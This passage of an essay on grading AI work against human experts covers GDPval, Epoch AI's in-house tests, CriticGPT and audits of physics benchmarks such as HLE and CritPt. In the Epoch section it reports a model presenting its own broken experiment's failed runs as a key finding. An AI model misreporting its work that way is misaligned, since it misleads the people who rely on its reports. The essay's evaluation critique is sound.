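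The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. A model that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40 is level with the human, but its "win or tie" rate is 60%. Treating 50% as equality therefore overstates the model's performance unless ties are rare.

### What a blind grader notices

Removing the labels doesn't always hide who did the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognized AI writing could have marked it up or down depending on whether they liked it. Asking graders to guess the source after each verdict would show how often they can tell.

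Presentation had a large effect. GPT-5 tended to lose because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a prompt telling it to convert its documents into images and inspect them before finishing. The squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often, although the prompt added no knowledge of accounting or law. It was reasonable for graders to penalise the squares, since a client would object to them too, but the win rate combines how professional the work looks with whether its content is right.

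Counting only wins and losses also treats a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would do harm in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", and roughly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work.

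An employer would care a lot about the 3%. Two models could have the same win rate in blind comparisons even if one lost only on style and the other occasionally recommended fraud. A rubric with large penalties for harmful advice would separate them. Blind comparison alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to use a model in medicine or law. It is better suited to work like preparing a sales presentation, where the worst likely outcome is a weak presentation.

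### How often graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a model the researchers trained to make the same comparisons agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

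Two graders who tossed coins would agree about 50% of the time, so the experts did 21 points better than chance and the model did 16 points better. The five-point gap is therefore about a quarter of the experts' above-chance agreement.

A model can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. The arithmetic that recovers reviewers' accuracies from their agreement rates applies here too. If one deliverable in each pair really is better, and experts identify it independently and with equal accuracy, 71% agreement implies that each expert picks it about 82% of the time. The trained model would pick it 75% of the time, and a majority of three experts would pick it 92% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with an individual expert on 82% of pairs, well above the 71% on which two experts agree.

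This calculation doesn't work if experts want different things. If half prefer a brief report and half a thorough one, neither is better, and a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. The graders' written explanations help distinguish these differences in preference from mistakes, such as one grader missing a wrong total.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, that difference shrinks, and a team will need more graders per comparison to measure it. Measuring it within a single occupation is even harder, because the public set has only five tasks for each of the 44 occupations. The standard error of a win rate from five tasks can be as high as 22 percentage points.

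The trained grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which is consistent with other evidence that models favour their own writing. The researchers also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them, for example when that required internet access or listening to music. They made the grader public but still recommend human experts.

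Later users have often skipped the experts because of the cost. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI deliverables with the GDPval experts' work. The judge also receives the task's rubric, and each candidate appears first equally often so that a bias toward the first position favours neither side. In a check with two other models, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts on a slightly different measure. Models with similar training may share a bias toward long or tidy documents, so their agreement doesn't show that they are better judges. Finding out whether accountants agree with the models would require accountants to judge a sample of new comparisons.

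### When an organisation grades by its own standard

GDPval's graders know the occupation but not the particular workplace a task comes from. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private data or a company's own software, and put the full context into each request. When they shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. In ordinary jobs, employees have to find much of this context themselves.

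Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, tested models on its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small first attempt, in which one Epoch AI researcher chose three tasks, mostly from his own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it. The agents failed all three. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results by hand, using rubrics based on what they would expect from a human employee.

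*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. The staff's grades put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% on average, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

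Someone who does the work can notice mistakes that an outsider would accept. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who had never set up such an experiment might have taken this for an interesting result. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

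Hong and colleagues warn that scoring 65% on the rubric doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have passed mostly the easier items. The staff would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

The main weakness is that few employees at an organisation of this size know each job well enough to grade it, so one person's preferences may shape both the rubric and the score. If that person likes sparse charts, for example, the rubric will reward them. GDPval's experts had no such connection with the work, and they still disagreed often. Employees may also be strict with a machine that could replace them, or lenient if they hope to stop doing a tedious task.

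The test also had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from one task to another, the average gap has a standard error of 7.5 points. A difference of 17 points is then probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's October average would have been 68%. Dropping tasks that models can already do keeps the test useful, but it also makes the models look less able to automate Epoch's work as a whole than they are.

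Epoch's staff are the right graders for deciding which of its tasks to hand over to models, because they would have to use the work and correct its faults. Other organisations should treat the scores as a case study. Epoch could make the scores more informative by having staff grade a mix of unlabelled work from employees and models. If employees averaged 90% on the same rubrics, it would be unreasonable to expect 100% from a model. An outside researcher or designer could also regrade a few tasks to show how much the scores depend on Epoch's house style.

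### Work that the grader cannot check alone

Half of the public GDPval tasks take five hours or more, and a grader spends about an hour on each comparison. An hour is enough time to notice a missing page or a total that doesn't add up, but not to rebuild a complicated spreadsheet. Allowing more time works when the grader knows how to check the work and hasn't finished.

One GDPval task is to work out the profit and loss of a music tour. If a tour crosses several borders, a competent accountant grading the work may not know how each country taxes visiting performers, and another hour with the spreadsheet won't help much. A tax specialist could settle that part in minutes. With a rubric, the team can send the specialist only the tax criterion and combine that verdict with the accountant's verdicts on the other criteria. In a blind comparison, even with the specialist's advice, the accountant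 still has to decide whether a tax error outweighs a clearer layout, and two accountants given the same advice may decide differently.

If no suitable specialist is available, or there is too much work to check, a model can write the grader a critique that quotes parts of the work and describes the problems in them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to do this for code.

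The researchers needed mistakes they knew existed, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without help and wrote their own critiques. Raters saw four critiques side by side, without knowing their sources, and judged whether each had caught the bug. The researchers showed the critiques together because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than from one task to the next.

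The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could surely have beaten the models. The study therefore compared the models with typical paid reviewers, not the best available programmers, and the models are now two years out of date.

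The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial objections far more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims will find more real bugs but also report more false ones. In another test, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. They found more of the serious problems than people working alone and about as many as CriticGPT, and they made fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT.

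### When the expert adopts the assistant's mistakes

An AI assistant can also make a reviewer worse. In the CriticGPT test, people working with the critic model made more false and trivial claims than people working alone. The reviewers deleted many of the model's bad comments but kept others, most of which they would not have made themselves. This is direct evidence that reviewers adopt an assistant's errors, although the measure counts both invented bugs and quibbles.

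A second result is harder to interpret. CriticGPT reviewed answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

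Part of the fourfold difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem. If the critic had reported problems in half of the answers, including all the ones that unaided raters would have marked down, the fair comparison would be 24% with 12%. Some raters may also have accepted a convincing criticism of a sound answer, since nobody had planted the mistakes.

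CriticGPT's reviewers were experienced contractors, not credentialed specialists. Huang and colleagues tested specialists, who judged claims far more accurately once they could weigh evidence from AI agents. Because that gain is a net figure, it doesn't show how often an agent persuaded a specialist to abandon a correct verdict.

Whether assistance helps depends on how good the expert already is. Let *a* be her accuracy alone on pass-or-fail verdicts, and *c* the assistant's, and assume that their mistakes are independent. When she is wrong and the assistant is right, she accepts the correction a fraction *g* of the time. When she is right and the assistant is wrong, she accepts the mistake a fraction *h* of the time. Her accuracy with the assistant is then

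*a* + (1 − *a*)*cg* − *a*(1 − *c*)*h*

The table uses an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and experts who accept 60% of the useful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones.

| Accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.4 points | 4.2 points | 80.2% |
| 90% | 4.8 points | 5.4 points | 89.4% |

The weaker expert improves by about ten points, while the stronger one gets slightly worse, even though she rejects most of the bad advice. More of her verdicts were already correct, so the advice she accepts introduces more mistakes than it fixes. A team that tests an assistant on generalists and then gives it to its best specialists could therefore lower their accuracy without noticing.

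Pre-filled forms probably make the problem worse, because the expert reads the model's assessment before forming her own. It is safer to have her record a verdict before seeing the critique, then let her revise it. The team keeps both verdicts and can see how often she changed her mind. To estimate *h*, the team can add false criticisms to work it knows is sound. If she accepts 12 out of 40, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 points. She should be told in advance that some criticisms will be false, which is fairer to her and may make her read them all more carefully.

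Two reviewers on a panel who use the same assistant may adopt the same mistake, which raises their agreement but lowers their accuracy. The team could give them different assistants or leave one of them unaided. It should also avoid taking critiques from the model that produced the work, or a closely related one, since either may miss the same errors. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work.

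It can be hard to ensure that reviewers work unaided, because contractors at home can open a chatbot on another screen, as the retail specialist did when her time limit was shortened. A study meant to compare assisted and unaided experts working at home may instead compare people who use the team's assistant with people who use their own.

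## What counts as an expert-validated answer

A dataset that experts have worked on is usually described as "expert-validated", whether or not they had help. The term can mean that a reviewer spent five minutes on each answer, or that two specialists solved every question from scratch. Readers need to know what kind of evidence supports a reference answer, and most current practice falls into five levels.

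### Five levels of validation

The question about fat and pancreatic cancer could pass through all five.

1. The author's word. A gastroenterologist writes that a patient who is losing weight should not cut down on fat, and gives a rationale.
2. A plausibility check. A reviewer reads the question, answer and rationale and finds nothing wrong with them.
3. An independent solution. A second expert answers the question without seeing the reference answer and reaches the same conclusion.
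4. Adjudication with a rebuttal. An expert who disagrees gives her reasons, the author replies, and a third person decides between them.
5. Outside confirmation. An experiment, an authoritative record or a machine-checked proof settles the matter. Here it might be a trial comparing the weight of patients on different diets.

The third level is a much stronger test than the second. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong reference answers. A reviewer who has just read a persuasive rationale accepts most of the wrong answers along with the right ones. A second expert working alone fails to reach some right answers but seldom makes the same mistake as the author.

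| | Right answers that pass (of 900) | Wrong answers that pass (of 100) | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the rationale | 882 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Second expert solves the question alone | 720 | 4 | 0.6% |

Independent solving leaves 276 answers unmatched, 180 of them correct, and someone has to determine which ones are right. The author should take part, because he may know a convention or a result that the second expert doesn't. But he shouldn't make the final decision, because he has an interest in his answer being judged correct.

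Outside confirmation also has weaknesses. An experiment may not replicate, and people can misread a record, as apparently happened with the pharmaceutical standard behind HLE's question on ampules. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows, but a mathematician must check that the formal statement matches the question in English. SciPredict, the test of predicting experimental outcomes, took its reference answers from published results, but few benchmarks of expert knowledge can do that.

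### The Yale physics audit

Physicists who use AI models in their work have reported much better results than the physics benchmarks suggest. To find out why, Ali Ansari and colleagues at Yale University and Jump Trading audited six of those benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026). They checked text-only questions with one definite answer and traced each apparent failure to the model, the grading software or the benchmark itself.

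A problem in PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight *P*, with a fourth ball resting on top. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the grading software compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero. The auditors called this a grader error.

A benchmark error is a wrong reference answer or a faulty question. One HLE question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference answer was −√2. Even a five-minute review could have caught this error, because no cosine is greater than 1 and so the ratio can't be negative. The question's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2.

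The model also made real mistakes. In all four attempts at a quantum field theory question, it correctly found three numbers (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

| | All cases | Traced to the model | Traced to the grader | Traced to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics questions | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
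| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases (6%), but that total combines two kinds of audit. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the auditors examined questions regardless of the model's answers, so the model may not have lost marks on some of the 51 questions they found faulty. For the other four benchmarks, they examined only questions the model had failed, and traced 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. They recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, even if the model's physics was also wrong, so the model may have made errors in more than 12 of these cases.

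Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both grade by fixed rules. Better software would fix most of these without any change to the questions.

### How the auditors got their questions

Appendix D of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes two procedures. For HLE, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the auditors were physics PhD students. They each chose an area of expertise and received questions they had not already reviewed. They were each asked to complete 30 reviews and could skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise. For each question, they saw the reference answer, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review.

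There were too few students to give every question two reviewers, so 54 of the 250 got only one. The two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the other 196 questions. In 34 of those disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault on only 22 questions, or 11% of the 196.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists picked problems that matched their expertise, and each problem went to one reviewer. CritPt's reviewers were professors, or researchers whose supervisors had endorsed them. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. They then checked the problem statement, the solution and the final answer, and repaired them where they could. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. The project team reviewed their submissions.

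CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so its reviewers had to derive new ones. Each new reference answer therefore depends mainly on one specialist's word, which is the first level of validation, even though that specialist was highly qualified and put a lot of effort into the answer.

The result for CMT-Benchmark is more surprising because a second member of its panel had checked each problem, yet the Yale reviewers found faults in 30 of the 50. One faulty problem used the Ising model, a standard description of interacting magnetic spins. The question was about the field strength at which the system changes its behaviour, but it did not specify whether the spins formed a line or a grid, which affects the answer. The reference answer also left out a true statement.

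Close colleagues may not notice an unstated assumption because they all make it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that domain experts are the people least likely to spell out their assumptions, since they take the context for granted. A reviewer from a neighbouring field may be more useful than another insider for catching this kind of fault.

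### Comparing different sets of questions

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The auditors had removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the two percentages refer to different sets. Converting them into numbers of questions shows where the rise came from. (The scores average four attempts, which is why the counts aren't whole numbers.)

| | Right before the audit, of 202 | Right after the audit, of 116 |
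|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5 (47.3%) | 91.2 (78.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 (47.0%) | 87.8 (75.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 (41.0%) | 75.2 (64.9%) |

All three models got fewer questions right after the audit than before, but their percentage scores rose because the auditors had removed questions that the models nearly always failed. This correction is fair if all 86 removed questions were faulty. If 20 of them were sound and GPT-5.6-Sol had got them wrong, restoring them would give it a score of about 67% on 136 questions.

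How the auditors chose questions also affects what "validated" means here. They examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in up to five attempts. The other 104 stayed in without review because the model had matched the reference answer at least once. Those 104 make up most of the 116 questions in the corrected set, so it is unsurprising that GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% of the set at least once in four new attempts.

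This may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over its competitors. It was level with Claude Fable 5 before the audit and three points ahead afterwards, because the audit deleted more of the questions Fable had answered correctly. A three-point gap could easily be chance, but using the failures of several companies' models would have avoided the doubt.

CMT-Benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because the reviewers repaired 29 problems and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping one problem can account for little more than one point of that increase, so nearly all of it came from the repairs. The comparison is still imperfect because adding a missing assumption may also make a problem easier.

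On CritPt, the score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but the problem set changed again, because specialists were available for only 56 of the 70 problems. An independent testing firm had measured the original score, which is equivalent to solving 22.6 of the 70 problems. Even if all of those were among the 56, the model would have scored 40% on the smaller set, so the choice of problems explains at most 8 points of the rise. Yet the Yale team measured 82.6% on those 56 problems before editing any of them.

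Most of the rise therefore came from changes in how the team ran and graded the model. They judged its answers against their own solutions, used a different grader and gave the model coding tools. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two added only the last five points. The 14 problems without a specialist may well be in the narrowest subfields, where the model could be weaker. But even if it had failed all 14, it would still have scored about 69% overall.

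The finding that CritPt had many faults has some independent support. The Yale paper reports that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Comparing which problems the two groups corrected, and how, would be useful.

### Why 86 of 202 exceeds HLE's own estimate

HLE's organisers reported disagreement rates of 15.4% for the whole benchmark and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The Yale auditors removed 43% of the physics questions. Their focus on failed questions can't explain the difference, because the 43% is a share of all 202 physics questions, with the 104 unexamined ones counted as sound, so if anything it is too low.

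A broader definition of a fault probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. The Yale auditors rejected questions for ambiguity or a missing assumption, even if the reference answer was the one most physicists would give. In HLE's student audit, question authors could also explain apparent mistakes, whereas the Yale students had no author to ask. They also had an AI-written review, which may have persuaded some of them that a sound question was faulty.

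*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions, excluding multiple-choice questions and those that required only recall. It found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer, a share close to the organisers' 15.4%. The researchers also dropped 11 questions while labelling solutions, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. If none of the 11 was among the 16, up to 27% of the questions would have some fault.

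So HLE's estimate may be about right for wrong answers, while a larger share of its physics questions are too poorly specified to grade fairly. It is unclear how much larger that share is. Even 27% is well below 43%, and the physics questions may be worse than the benchmark as a whole.

### How wrong answers cap a score

Let *w* be the share of reference answers that are wrong and *a* the share of questions with correct reference answers that a model gets right. If the model never matches a wrong reference answer, its score is (1 − *w*)*a*. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the other questions right scores 0.82 × 0.95, or 77.9%, and a perfect model scores 82%.

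| Wrong reference answers | Right on 80% of sound questions | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| 18% | 65.6% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| 30% | 56.0% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 70.0% |

Wrong answers in a benchmark also hide progress. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on sound questions has halved its mistakes. But with 18% of the benchmark's answers wrong, its apparent failure rate falls by only about one-sixth, from 26.2% to 22.1%. Four-fifths of the remaining failures come from those wrong answers, so anyone studying the failures to learn what the model can't do would mostly be studying the question writers' mistakes.

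If the model matches a share *m* of the wrong answers, its score is (1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*. The cap should therefore use the share of wrong answers rather than the larger share of questions with any fault. For example, 30 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 problems were faulty, so a model that never matched the reference answer on a faulty problem could have scored at most 40%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61% before any repairs, so it must have matched the reference on at least a third of the faulty problems, presumably because it often made the same unstated assumption as the problem's author.

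A score above the cap is a warning sign. If an estimated 18% of the answers are wrong and a model scores 90%, either the estimate is too high or the model is reproducing wrong answers. It may make the same mistakes as the authors, or its training data may have included the answers.

### Two corrected versions of HLE

HLE-Verified keeps all 2,500 questions but sorts them into three groups. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, answer and rationale separately, and had AI models attempt each question up to eight times. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged, requiring that the question and answer have no problems and no serious risk of ambiguity.

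Two expert teams worked independently on the questions that seemed repairable. Each team corrected the question first, then the solution and then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. The company's experts then chose one version or combined the two, producing 1,143 revised questions. They limited these repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could determine correctness reliably. The other 689 questions stay in the release with the label "uncertain".

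Some of the 1,143 revisions may have corrected only the rationale, so they don't show that 46% of HLE's answers were wrong. Model scores allow a rough check. Models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about 18% to 33% of the set.

The repaired questions have stronger validation than the 668 that passed unchanged, because two teams worked on each repair independently, while the experts who approved the unchanged questions could see the reference answers. But the procedure gives the original authors no chance to defend their work.

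HLE's organisers have released their own corrected version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the organisers cleaned and refined the original questions "with input from research communities". This description doesn't identify the communities, the rule for keeping a question or the number of answers revised, so readers can't tell from it alone how far the questions were validated beyond HLE's original review.

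HLE-Diamond leaves out at least 1,500 of the original questions, probably not all because they contained errors. Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions in the full HLE, which leaves 342 with images. HLE-Diamond has 728 text-only questions and 272 with images. If these all come from the public set, the organisers kept 80% of the image questions but only 34% of the text-only ones. The text-only questions seem unlikely to have been so much less accurate, so the organisers probably also selected for variety or difficulty. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on HLE therefore doesn't measure how many errors they removed.

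Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original HLE and CritPt as legacy benchmarks. For its main index, the company uses 40 of the 70 problems in the revised CritPt v2, having removed the 30 that seven leading models solved in every attempt. Filtering for difficulty in this way raises the share of any errors that survived the revision. Three wrong reference answers would be 4.3% of the 70 problems but 7.5% of the 40.

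### Errors in the experts' own solutions

Even a leading specialist can get a familiar calculation wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem needed a known solution that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, it took one contributor about a day to rework a five-dimensional calculation about black holes for four dimensions.

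The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of but did not reject those that AI could solve, so filtering for difficulty can't explain the errors the organisers found. They also supplied values for the quantities in each formula, so that the answer was a number software could check. This avoided the kind of mistake that PHYBench's grader made with the rope.

At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. With web search and coding tools, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

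This is stronger evidence than an outside reviewer's verdict, because the contributors had to admit mistakes in their own specialty. The 49 matches are also some evidence that the reference answers are correct, since two people who make separate mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number to several digits, though they may easily choose the same wrong option out of five.

A shared source could still mislead both the contributor and Astra. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers, and Astra solved 46 of them without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. If a contributor copied a wrong formula from a paper, Astra might have used it too. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems. If Astra and a contributor made the same error, Astra's answer would have matched the reference answer, and nobody would have had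 a reason to look for the error.

After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. The organisers changed the grading key to accept the choices the models had made. That was fair to the models tested, but a later model that makes a different but equally reasonable choice would lose the mark.

The only problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. The organisers say the solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so a strict auditor might have recorded it as a benchmark error too.

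### Using models to find the errors

In both physics projects, experts used a model's answers to decide where to look for errors, and the researchers then scored the same model on the corrected set. This saves a lot of time, but it is partly circular. When experts review only the model's failures, every mark they change goes from wrong to right, and every question they delete is one the model had failed, so its score can only rise. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, the error goes unreviewed and the model still gets credit for it.

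Models can also report faults that don't exist. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 42% in medicine. To test how reliable such reports are, the researchers compared an earlier model's findings with lists of faults that people had compiled.

| | Known faults that the model found | Its findings that matched a known fault |
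|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (computer tasks) | 14 of 21 | 58% |
| BixBench (biology data analysis) | 15 of 24 | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 10 of 12 | 41% |

The figures for Terminal-Bench 2 are the most convincing, because its maintainers had found and fixed the faults without seeing the model's report. Some of the unmatched findings were probably real faults missing from the lists. The researchers reviewed 11 further findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand and confirmed eight. Even so, a team that deleted every question a model flagged would lose many good ones.

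When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported faults from Terminal-Bench 2 and from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, average performance rose by nearly 10% on each. This increase doesn't prove that the deletions were justified, because removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise the average.

The best safeguard is to require a reason that another expert can check without trusting the model. A reviewer could write "the ratio can't be negative", for example, but not "three models gave a different answer". Reviewers should also reach their own verdict before they see the model's. The specialists on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark came close by outlining an approach first, but the students who reviewed the other benchmarks had an AI review from the start.

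Teams can reduce the remaining bias in how they choose questions and report results. They can collect failures from several companies' models and add a random sample of the questions the models got right. They should consult the author before changing an answer. They should also test at least one model that played no part in the audit, since its score can't have benefited from the choice of questions in the same way.

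### What a dataset should disclose

None of the datasets in this table reached the fifth level as a whole, and most contain answers at more than one level.

| | Level of most answers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2 | Students solved samples in full and discussed disagreements with the authors (level 4) |
| HLE physics questions after the Yale audit | 2, from HLE's original review | Yale auditors examined 12 of the 116 |
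| CMT-Benchmark after repair | Between 2 and 3 | The reviewer outlined an approach before reading the solution |
| CritPt after repair | 1, a new solution by one specialist | The project team reviewed the submission |
| HLE-Verified, 668 unchanged questions | 2 | AI models also attempted the questions |
| HLE-Verified, 1,143 revised questions | 3 | In-house experts decided, without a rebuttal from the author |
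| HLE-Diamond | At least 2, from HLE's original review | Unspecified "input from research communities" |
| TheoPhysEval | 1 | Contributors reconsidered disputed answers after a model disagreed |

A dataset described as expert-validated should include the validation level of each answer, since an average hides the weak ones. It should also show whether the checker saw the reference answer, the rationale or an AI system's opinion before reaching a verdict. Each checker should be identified by name, or by a code if the name has to stay private, along with their field, training and any ties to the companies whose models the benchmark tests.

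A team that reports an error rate should also state its rule for rejecting an answer, how it settled disputes, and whether the author could reply. It should report how many questions it kept, revised, deleted and never examined, and give a reason for each change. It should name any models that helped filter, check or repair the questions. If it reports scores before and after corrections, it should also give the score before corrections on only the questions it kept, so that readers can separate the effect of corrected answers from the effect of changing the set of questions.

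For HLE's physics questions after the Yale audit, the central facts fit into a short statement:

GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the 202 questions after up to five attempts at each, and physics PhD students reviewed those 98. They saw the reference answer, the model's answer and an AI-written review. Two students reviewed each of 84 questions, and one student reviewed each of the other 14. The paired reviewers disagreed on 24 questions, which a third review settled. The auditors removed 86 of the 98 questions and kept 12. They kept the remaining 104 questions without review because the model had matched the reference answers.

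All these figures are in the audit's tables and appendices or follow from them by subtraction, so the team could have published such a statement alongside the dataset with almost no extra work.
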